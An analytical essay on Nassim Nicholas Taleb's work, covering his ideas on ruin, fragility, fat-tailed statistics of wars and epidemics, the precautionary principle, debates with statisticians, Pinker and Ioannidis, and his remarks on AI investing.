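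Few things outside financial contracts are convex over their whole range. For example, lifting a somewhat heavier weight strengthens a muscle, but a much heavier one tears it. Convexity also costs money, as it did in the Kurtosis fund's three losing years.

In *Skin in the Game* (2018), Taleb argues that people who make risky decisions should bear part of the losses. He had already made the case in his 2010 paper on the financial crisis. A bank manager who earns a yearly bonus on profits keeps the bonuses even if a later loss wipes those profits out. In effect, the shareholders have given the manager a free call option on the company. The manager does best by taking bets that usually earn a little and occasionally lose a great deal, and collecting as many bonuses as possible before a large loss. Taleb's remedy was that the captain should go down with the ship, and he wanted this rule to cover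 rating agencies, forecasters and the committee for the Nobel prize in economics.

Taleb argues that decisions are fair and sound only if the people making them share the risk. His case is stronger on fairness. It is plainly unfair for bankers to keep the gains and leave taxpayers with the losses. But bearing losses does not always make people careful. Niederhoffer lost his firm by selling puts in 1997 and was selling options again by 2002.

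The book's other main argument, about ruin, is sound regardless of one's view of bankers. If 100 people go to a casino for a day and the 28th loses everything, the 29th is unaffected. But if one person goes for 100 days and loses everything on day 28, that person can't play on day 29. Suppose each day carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything and otherwise brings a 2 percent gain. The average over many gamblers is a gain of 0.98 percent a day, which compounds to about 2.65 times the original stake after 100 days, but only 37 percent of them (0.99¹⁰⁰) still have any money. The survivors each have more than seven times their stake, which keeps the average high and makes it a poor guide for someone betting their life savings.

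Taleb set out the mathematics separately in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which is free to download. Much of the book is about what he calls preasymptotics, or how statistical methods behave with the limited data available in practice. Under the law of large numbers, a sample average converges to the true average if one exists, but with fat tails this can take longer than a human lifetime. His curriculum vitae, which includes papers from 2026, lists no book published since, only a second technical volume, *Fragility, Risk, and Convexity*, that has yet to appear.

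### University posts

Taleb taught at universities throughout the years he wrote these books. NYU's profile and his curriculum vitae list mostly the same posts, but some of the dates differ.

| Post | NYU's dates | Taleb's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Courant Institute, NYU: fellow and adjunct professor | December 1999 to December 2005 | 1999–2007 |
| University of Massachusetts Amherst: Dean's Professor | January 2005 to January 2006 | 2005–2007 |
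| London Business School: visiting research professor | December 2007 to January 2009 | 2007–2009 |
| NYU's engineering school: Distinguished Professor of Risk Engineering | Listed as retired, no dates | 2008–2022 |
| Saïd Business School, Oxford: Distinguished Research Scholar | Not listed | 2009–2013 |
| American University of Beirut | Not listed | Current |

Taleb's dates for Courant look more likely, because NYU-Poly announced in 2008 that he had taught at Courant for eight years. The Oxford dates come from his own account.

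NYU's engineering school, then called the Polytechnic Institute and now Tandon, had appointed him by September 14, 2008, when Edge published his essay under the new title. He belonged to the Department of Finance and Risk Engineering, according to NYU Tandon's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb Honored for Exploring Methods of Decision-Making in Complex Situations*. He also co-directed the school's Research Center for Risk Engineering, according to the Carnegie Council. The Royal Society of Arts describes his program there as developing rules for making decisions with incomplete information.

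The university's announcement said that Taleb liked the idea of joining an engineering school rather than one geared towards the social sciences. He wrote on Edge that he checked "that there was not a single economist in the building" before accepting.

Taleb's professorship of risk engineering was part time. World Health Network, a group that campaigns on pandemics, calls it "only a quarter time position" in its biography of him, and his publisher Penguin says he paid for his own research. His curriculum vitae describes his earlier academic posts as part time too. NYU writes that he began a "full-time career in research" after trading, but this refers to how he spent his time, not the terms of his professorship.

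Taleb retired from NYU in 2022, according to his curriculum vitae, and has since worked at the American University of Beirut. A notice for a lecture there, *Nassim Nicholas Taleb to Deliver a Public Talk at the American University* (2024), lists him in the Department of Industrial Engineering and Management. He also founded the Real World Risk Institute, which runs short courses, with the mathematician Raphael Douady and Robert Frey, a former manager at the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies.

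### What the statisticians objected to

The professional journal *The American Statistician* published three articles on *The Black Swan* in August 2007, with a reply from Taleb. In the extracts on MacTutor, all three articles recommend the book but also criticize it.

Lund agreed with the book's central premise, that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than the average, and joked about giving Taleb his money to manage. He also called the book reckless and "ubiquitously naive". He responded to the story of the kidnapped daughter by asking what exactly was being modelled. A casino's model of its roulette tables can work perfectly well without covering kidnappings, but a casino that uses it to judge all its risks is making the mistake Taleb describes.

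Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, the journal's editors, recommended the book for its stimulating ideas but "not necessarily for its correctness". They wrote that Taleb had met a few statisticians who ignore outliers and had concluded that all statisticians do, like someone in the book's main example who has seen only white swans.

Aaron Brown, who later criticized Universa's percentages, declined to write a proper review because Taleb was a friend. He thought Taleb was "maybe 20 percent wrong" and that little in the book was new to statisticians. The economist Paul Davidson similarly argued in 2010 that Taleb's idea was equivalent to the account of uncertainty that Frank Knight had published in 1921.

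Brown's most specific complaint was that Taleb ignored entire subfields of statistics, including nonparametric and robust methods. Nonparametric methods do not assume that the data follow a particular curve, and robust methods keep a few extreme values from distorting the result. Taleb answered that no method can create information that the data lack.

Taleb is right about rare events. The bootstrap, a common nonparametric technique, draws new samples from the observed data, so it cannot produce a loss larger than the worst on record. Robust methods estimate a typical value well but can hide the cases that matter most. If an insurer has 99 claims of $1,000 and one of $10 million, the median claim is $1,000 but the average is about $101,000, so setting premiums by the median would bankrupt the insurer.

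But Brown also objected to how the book portrays statisticians, and Taleb's answer does not address that. People who spend their careers building methods that do not rely on the bell curve obviously do not think everything follows it. Statisticians also use extreme value theory to extrapolate beyond the data. It assumes that the far tail has a certain mathematical shape and uses the largest observations to estimate how quickly the tail thins out. Because this assumption takes the place of missing data, the results are only as good as the assumption. Taleb later used such methods in his research with Pasquale Cirillo.

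Taleb also replied that the book criticises statistics only in "a very narrow (but consequential) set of circumstances". This describes his argument fairly but understates how broadly the book criticises statistics. In its *Glossary*, he lists statisticians, along with economists and CEOs, among the experts who are no more able than anyone else, and calls the bell curve the "Great Intellectual Fraud".

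A year later, Taleb's tone was closer to that of his reply. The mathematician John D. Cook reported in *Black swan talk* that Taleb was far more subdued in person at the statisticians' 2008 meeting in Denver, though his message was essentially the same. In the Edge essay that September, Taleb praised professional statisticians as self-critical and blamed the regulators and risk managers who use statisticians' tools without understanding them.

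### Whether *The Black Swan* predicted the 2008 crisis

*The Black Swan* came out in April 2007, a few months before the credit markets seized up. A page on Taleb's website, *The Black Swan: Quotes & Warnings that the Imbeciles Chose to Ignore*, collects the passages that seem to foresee the crisis. In the book, he wrote that banks were merging into a few giants that all resembled and depended on one another. Crises would therefore become rarer but more severe, and "when one fails, they all fall". He also wrote that Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite".

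Taleb wrote these lines before the crisis. An early review, *Embrace Black Swans to Avoid Financial Disaster, Urges Taleb*, already quotes the passage about the banks. In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae, and the failure of Lehman Brothers set off a panic that threatened most of the other banks. Both passages hold up well as warnings about where the system was weak.

They are not a forecast of the crisis, however, because they give no date or trigger and do not mention falling house prices or a wave of mortgage defaults. Taleb has also pointed to an earlier New York Times article that quoted him on Fannie Mae. Salmon (2008), in *Nassim Taleb and the Ubiquity of Moral Hazard*, found Taleb's comments in it "pretty vague". Taleb had said that the company relied on computer models that could not capture black swans. The article was about the danger from interest rates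 and played down the risk of defaults, which later brought the company down. Salmon argues that if Fannie Mae had acted on the article, it would have hedged against the wrong risk.

Taleb says that a banking crisis was unavoidable and "NOT A BLACK SWAN", just as a drunk pilot will eventually crash, so he does not claim to have predicted a black swan. This is consistent with his use of the term, though it can seem contradictory because the book made his name as a theorist of the unpredictable. In a footnote to a later edition's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he writes that whether something is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. Similarly, the crisis could surprise the banks but not Taleb.

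In *Black swans and dark matter* (2008), the economist John Quiggin credited Taleb with predicting a global financial crisis but doubted that it was a black swan even for the banks. He wrote that their models left it out, but that a model that included it would have ruled out many deals they badly wanted to do. If Quiggin is right, the bankers' incentives, which Taleb also blamed, were a bigger problem than the limits of statistics.

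Taleb's warning is hard to prove wrong because it gave no date. The same passages would have fitted if the banks had collapsed in 2015 instead. He could have made the claim easier to test by giving Fannie Mae's debts as a multiple of its capital, the kind of measurement he had recommended in the dispute over Orange County. Universa's gains in October 2008 do not help to test the claim either, because its puts would have paid out in any severe enough crash, whatever the cause.

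The economist Gerald Musgrave reviewed *The Black Swan* for *Business Economics* in 2009 and rejected the idea that it had specifically predicted the crisis. He recalled thinking, when he first looked at the book in mid-2007, that it would get little attention if markets stayed steady and that people would call Taleb a genius if markets crashed. By the time NYU announced Taleb's appointment, his books had 1.4 million copies in print, and *The Black Swan* alone went on to sell more than three million.

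Those sales are weak evidence that he was right. Salmon noted in 2008 that Taleb's books sold three times as many copies in Britain as in the United States, which has about five times the population. His arguments were the same in both countries. Salmon argued that people read what others are reading, so a few of the 200,000 books published in Britain each year snowball, and luck largely determines which ones.

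## Research with Douady, Cirillo and Bar-Yam

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb argued mostly through stories and thought experiments. From 2012 he developed several of his ideas in technical papers with other researchers. Raphael Douady, a mathematician at the French research agency CNRS, helped him define fragility. Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician then at Delft University of Technology, studied deaths in wars and epidemics with him. Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist at the New England Complex Systems Institute, wrote with him about risks that could ruin everyone at once.

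### Measuring fragility

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, call something fragile if its extreme losses grow when its surroundings become more variable. They pick a central value Ω and a breaking point K somewhere below it, and compare two quantities:

s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x)·f(x) dx over all x below Ω, and ξ = ∫ (Ω − x)·f(x) dx over all x below K.

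Here f(x) is the probability density of outcome x. s⁻ measures variation on the bad side of the center, while ξ includes only bad outcomes beyond K. Fragility is ∂ξ/∂s⁻, the rate at which ξ rises with s⁻.

If outcomes follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the breaking point is −3, then ξ is about 0.0044. Raising the standard deviation by 10 percent also raises s⁻ by 10 percent, but it raises ξ by 140 percent, to about 0.0106, so a small error in estimating ordinary variation causes a large error in estimating disasters.

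Nobody knows f for a real bank or bridge, so Taleb and Douady prove that fragility of this kind goes together with losses that accelerate as shocks get larger. Small shocks do nothing to a coffee cup, for example, but a big one destroys it. If the damage were proportional to the size of the shock, the earth's tiny earthquakes, about 8,000 a day, would have broken the cup long ago.

Their test checks for this acceleration by comparing the average result of a smaller and a larger shock with the result of the shock midway between them, a comparison Taleb also used in *Antifragile*. Suppose a company's profit is 0 after a 5 percent fall in sales, −2 after a 10 percent fall and −10 after a 15 percent fall. The outer results average −5, and subtracting the middle result gives −5 − (−2) = −3, a sign of fragility because it is negative. If the middle result had been −5, the losses would have grown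 in a straight line and the test would have given zero.

Taleb and Douady would ask a bank that reports the effect of a 15 percent stock market fall to repeat the calculation for falls of 10 and 20 percent. They mention the bank Dexia, which ran into trouble days after passing a stress test. They also apply the test to a government that forecasts 9 percent unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. If the deficit would be 75 billion at 8 percent unemployment and 550 billion at 10 percent, the average of the two is 312.5 billion, so the forecast is 112.5 billion too low even if the government is right about unemployment on average.

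The test requires only two more runs of the bank's existing model. It can work even with a poor model, just as an inaccurate ruler can still show that a child is growing. But Taleb and Douady acknowledge that it can't find a risk the model leaves out entirely. It can also miss a sudden jump in losses beyond the largest shock tested. A company with results of 0, −5 and −10 passes, even if a 20 percent fall in sales would bankrupt it, so they recommend trying larger shocks too. They claim that the test outperforms value at risk and ordinary stress tests, but they base this on theory, not on a record of which banks failed.

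### Deaths in wars and epidemics

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015, published in a physics journal in 2016), Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people. They used the same method in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) to study 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000. In both cases, they found that the chance of an event killing at least x people falls roughly as x^(−α) for large x, with α about 0.6.

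An α of 0.63 means the tail is extremely fat. Wars at least ten times as deadly are 10^(−0.63), or about 0.23, times as common, so each tenfold step up in size adds more than twice as many deaths as the step before. Without an upper limit on a war's deaths, the average would be infinite, as it is for any α of 1 or less.

The average can't really be infinite, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transform each death toll Y into a number without an upper limit:

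Z = L − H·ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)],

where L is the minimum size they consider and H is the world's population, 7.2 billion in the war study. The transformation barely changes events of the size seen so far. A war that killed 73 million, their figure for the Second World War, becomes 73.4 million. But 3.6 billion becomes about 5 billion, and as Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity. They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve from extreme value theory, to the values of Z above a threshold. Finally they reverse the transformation, which puts the limit back, and calculate an average that is large but finite. They call it the shadow mean.

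| | Wars | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Period | AD 1 to 2015 | 429 BC to 2020 |
| Events | 565 | 72 |
| Threshold for the tail | 145,000 deaths | 200,000 deaths |
| α (standard error of 1/α) | 0.63 (0.13) | 0.62 (0.52) |
| Recorded average above the threshold | 17.7 million | 13.9 million |
| Shadow mean above the threshold | 36.9 million | 20.1 million |

The war figures in the table scale each death toll to today's population, so the Second World War counts as about 228 million deaths. Recorded history understates the average death toll by a factor of about 2.1 for wars (1.85 to 2.88, depending on the threshold) and 1.45 for epidemics, because the largest events contribute much of the average and history contains too few of them.

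The deadliest conflict in the data, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19 percent of the world's population. The correction depends on Cirillo and Taleb's assumption that the same curve continues to 100 percent, which no one can test against the historical record.

Old death tolls are also very uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb treated each toll as a range and found that α hardly changed whichever value in the range they used. They also created 100,000 versions of the war data by randomly removing up to a tenth of the conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. α stayed below 1 in more than 99 percent of these versions.

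For epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb created 10,000 versions of the data in which each death toll could vary by up to 20 percent either way, and α was below 1 in all of them. But the real uncertainty is much larger. Their own table gives 25 million to 100 million deaths for the Plague of Justinian and 17 million to 100 million for the 1918 flu. They say their findings also hold with all the lowest or all the highest estimates, which is a better check.

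The small sample is a more serious problem. Only 25 epidemics lie above the threshold, and the standard error is so large that α is quite possibly above 1, which would make the average finite. Cirillo and Taleb concede this in a footnote. The war estimate is much firmer. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) also reports that a log-normal distribution fits the epidemic data about as well as a power law. A log-normal always has a finite average, but the comment's is so wide that its average is about 600 times its median. The recorded average of past epidemics would therefore still be a poor guide.

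### The dispute with Steven Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence, including war, has declined, citing in part the absence of a war between great powers since 1945, often called the Long Peace. Cirillo and Taleb answer that very large wars are so rare that a few decades without one are unremarkable. In their data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths start 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of 60 years without one is e^(−60/93), or about 52 percent.

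They also looked for a trend in the 504 conflicts since 1500, a period with better records. The gaps between large conflicts matched those of a process with a constant rate, and the number of conflicts did not differ significantly between successive periods. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb adds that the apparent drop after 1945 is an optical illusion, because whatever follows an exceptionally large event tends to look small.

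The calculation changes if deaths are measured as a share of the population. A critical forum post, *No peace in our time?*, points out that wars killing 10 million per 7.2 billion people should occur about every 37 years by the study's figures, but none has clearly happened since 1945. At that rate, the probability of 70 years without such a war is about 15 percent. Another version of the study gives an interval of 52 years, which raises the probability to 26 percent. Both figures give some support to Pinker's claim that the risk has fallen, but neither is low enough to establish it.

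Cirillo and Taleb object that scaling war deaths by population inflates the toll of ancient wars, and that people should not be content with a decline that is only relative to population. But someone who wants to know their own chance of dying in a war needs the population-scaled figure.

Cirillo and Taleb correctly write at one point that the data neither support nor contradict a structural change. But they also conclude that humanity has been "as violent as usual" over the past 500 years. Their tests don't establish this, because with so few very large wars, a test can easily miss a real change. Cirillo repeats the more careful point in the reference work *Forecasting* (2020), where he writes that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

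*Fooled by Belligerence* was Pinker's reply to an earlier piece by Taleb, "The Long Peace is a Statistical Illusion". Pinker said the attack surprised him, because his chapter on major wars opens with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, followed by a dozen on the fat tail of war deaths. The economist Michael Spagat has since noted that much of Pinker's book would stand even if war had not declined, because it also covers other kinds of violence.

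The two sides therefore agree on most of the statistics but disagree about whether anything else can show that war has become less likely. Cirillo and Taleb accept that someone might produce a convincing theory of a more peaceful future, but say the death counts cannot support it. They also warn that modern weapons and connections make a worldwide catastrophe possible for the first time. If so, the past is an unreliable guide to whether the risk of war is rising or falling, and a curve fitted to 2,000 years of wars may not predict the next one.

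### Repeated risks of ruin

In 2014 Taleb and Bar-Yam turned from measuring such risks to deciding which ones society should refuse. They wrote *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* with Douady, the philosopher Rupert Read and Joseph Norman, a data scientist at Bar-Yam's institute. The paper applies the arithmetic of the casino example in *Skin in the Game* to society as a whole. An action with a 0.1 percent chance of destroying everything may seem reasonable once, but after 1,000 repetitions the chance of ruin is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and it keeps rising towards certainty. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable.

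Taleb and his co-authors add that ruin is permanent, so its harm is effectively infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore does not work for risks of ruin.

Taleb, Douady, Bar-Yam and their co-authors would apply the precautionary principle only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, such as the extinction of humanity. In those cases, anyone who wants to introduce something would have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. The researchers leave local harms, however severe, to ordinary risk management. To the common criticism that the principle would stop anyone from crossing the road, they reply that one pedestrian's death does not spread to other pedestrians.

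Taleb and his co-authors mostly exclude nuclear power from the precautionary principle because a reactor accident, however bad, does limited and well-studied damage. They would apply the principle only if nuclear power grew so large that the danger stopped being local. They also exclude vaccines. They do apply it to genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and then can't be recalled. Farmers also plant the same few varieties over huge areas, and in 2014 almost 90 percent of US corn was genetically modified. Taleb and his co-authors argue that changes from traditional breeding spread slowly and harmful ones die out locally, while an engineered gene can reach farms everywhere before anyone discovers a problem.

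This shows that a mistake could spread, but not that it could cause ruin. A modified gene might spread through every cornfield in the world and do little harm. Explaining how a crop could destroy humanity or its food supply requires knowledge of biology. Taleb and his co-authors dismiss this requirement by saying that nobody asks an expert on roulette whether he is a carpenter. But the odds in roulette are known from the layout of the wheel, and no such odds are known for crops.

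The infinite-cost argument can also be used against a ban on genetic modification. If a new plant disease had even a tiny chance of wiping out the world's staple crops, and genetic modification could stop it, a ban would also carry an infinite expected cost. The authors reply to a milder version of this argument, about famine. They blame hunger on bad policy and note that the US burns over 40 percent of its corn as ethanol, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. This is a good reply about hunger today, but it does not settle the comparison between two infinite costs. They would probably answer that nature has survived trillions of small variations over 3 billion years, so the risks of leaving it alone are practically zero, but modern farming, with its huge fields of single crops, has no such record.

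Repeating a small risk of ruin also makes ruin almost certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. If people learn from each attempt and the risk halves every time, starting at 0.1 percent, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 0.2 percent. The principle is most convincing for actions that people will repeat indefinitely at the same risk, or whose first failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

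### The coronavirus note and the exchange with Ioannidis

Three of these authors applied the principle to the new virus on January 26, 2020, more than six weeks before the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) called for drastic early limits on travel and contact. They wrote that reducing mobility would cost something in the short term, but that failing to do so would "eventually cost everything", if not in this outbreak then in a later one.

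They argued that nearly all the uncertainty pointed towards a worse outcome. Air travel had made past outbreaks a poor guide to the speed of this one. Early estimates of how many people each patient infects tend to be too low, because a few "superspreaders" cause many of the infections and a small sample may contain none. Death rates also look too low at first because deaths come weeks after infections. The note does not mention that early counts miss many mild cases, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is.

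The warning was early and right about the danger of worldwide spread, but this does not confirm the stronger claim that repeated pandemics will eventually end in extinction. Bar-Yam did not regard the pandemic as a black swan; his interview with The Currency is titled *Yaneer Bar-Yam black swans are not predictable this event was predictable*.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, took nearly the opposite view, warning in March 2020 that governments were making enormous decisions without reliable data. In June, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) declared that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed, and the *International Journal of Forecasting* organized an exchange between Ioannidis and Taleb. According to the organizers' summary, *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis thought policymakers needed forecasts but had received unreliable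 and overly pessimistic ones, while Taleb thought nobody should base such decisions on a single predicted number.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, use the mathematics of exponential growth to explain why. Suppose infections grow at a continuous rate of 20 percent a day. After 30 days they will have multiplied by e⁶, or about 400. If the rate is equally likely to be 15 or 25 percent, they will have multiplied by either 90 or about 1,800, and the average is about 950. Uncertainty about the rate more than doubles the expected number, and a forecast based on the average rate misses this. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb on this point but added that "distributional forecasts are really hard".

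Ioannidis had also compared the daily risk of dying from the virus, for people under 65 in most of the hardest-hit places, with the risk of driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and his co-authors answered that car accidents are not contagious. A low risk to one person can still be a large risk to a country when each case causes others.

Ioannidis's group called the epidemic study biased because it selected only large epidemics, while tens of millions of small outbreaks must have died out after a few deaths. Taleb's side replied that extreme value theory is meant for studying extremes, and that random selections of 30 of the 72 epidemics gave similar values of α. This is a good defense of α, but the study starts with outbreaks that have already killed 1,000 people, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a new virus is to get that far. A government deciding what to do in January 2020 also needed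 that estimate, and the small outbreaks matter for making it.

Waiting for better data also does harm when infections are multiplying, and on this point Taleb's side has the better argument. Cheap measures work best early, before anyone can be sure they are necessary. By July Taleb and his co-authors favored border quarantines, face masks and limits on superspreading events, and described lockdowns as the result of not having taken such steps in time. Ioannidis was right that drastic measures can do lasting damage, and they said so too. They also argued that the economy would have suffered without government orders, citing the large drop in restaurant visits in Sweden, which had not imposed a lockdown.

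They add that a forecast can prove wrong because people acted on it, so its accuracy is a poor test of its value. This is true, but it applies equally to their own warnings. If strict early measures had stopped the virus in February, nobody could have shown whether they had been necessary.

### Remarks on AI

InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (October 9, 2026) reports an interview Taleb gave Bloomberg Television at the Greenwich Economic Forum. He called people naive for buying shares in any company connected with AI on the theory that a technology that changes the world must reward its developers. He said that pioneers almost never make the money and that nobody can predict which innovations will make AI effective or who will control them. One of his examples was Apple, which helped create the personal computer market and later came close to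 bankruptcy. But Apple recovered to become one of the most valuable companies in the world, so investors who kept their shares did extremely well.
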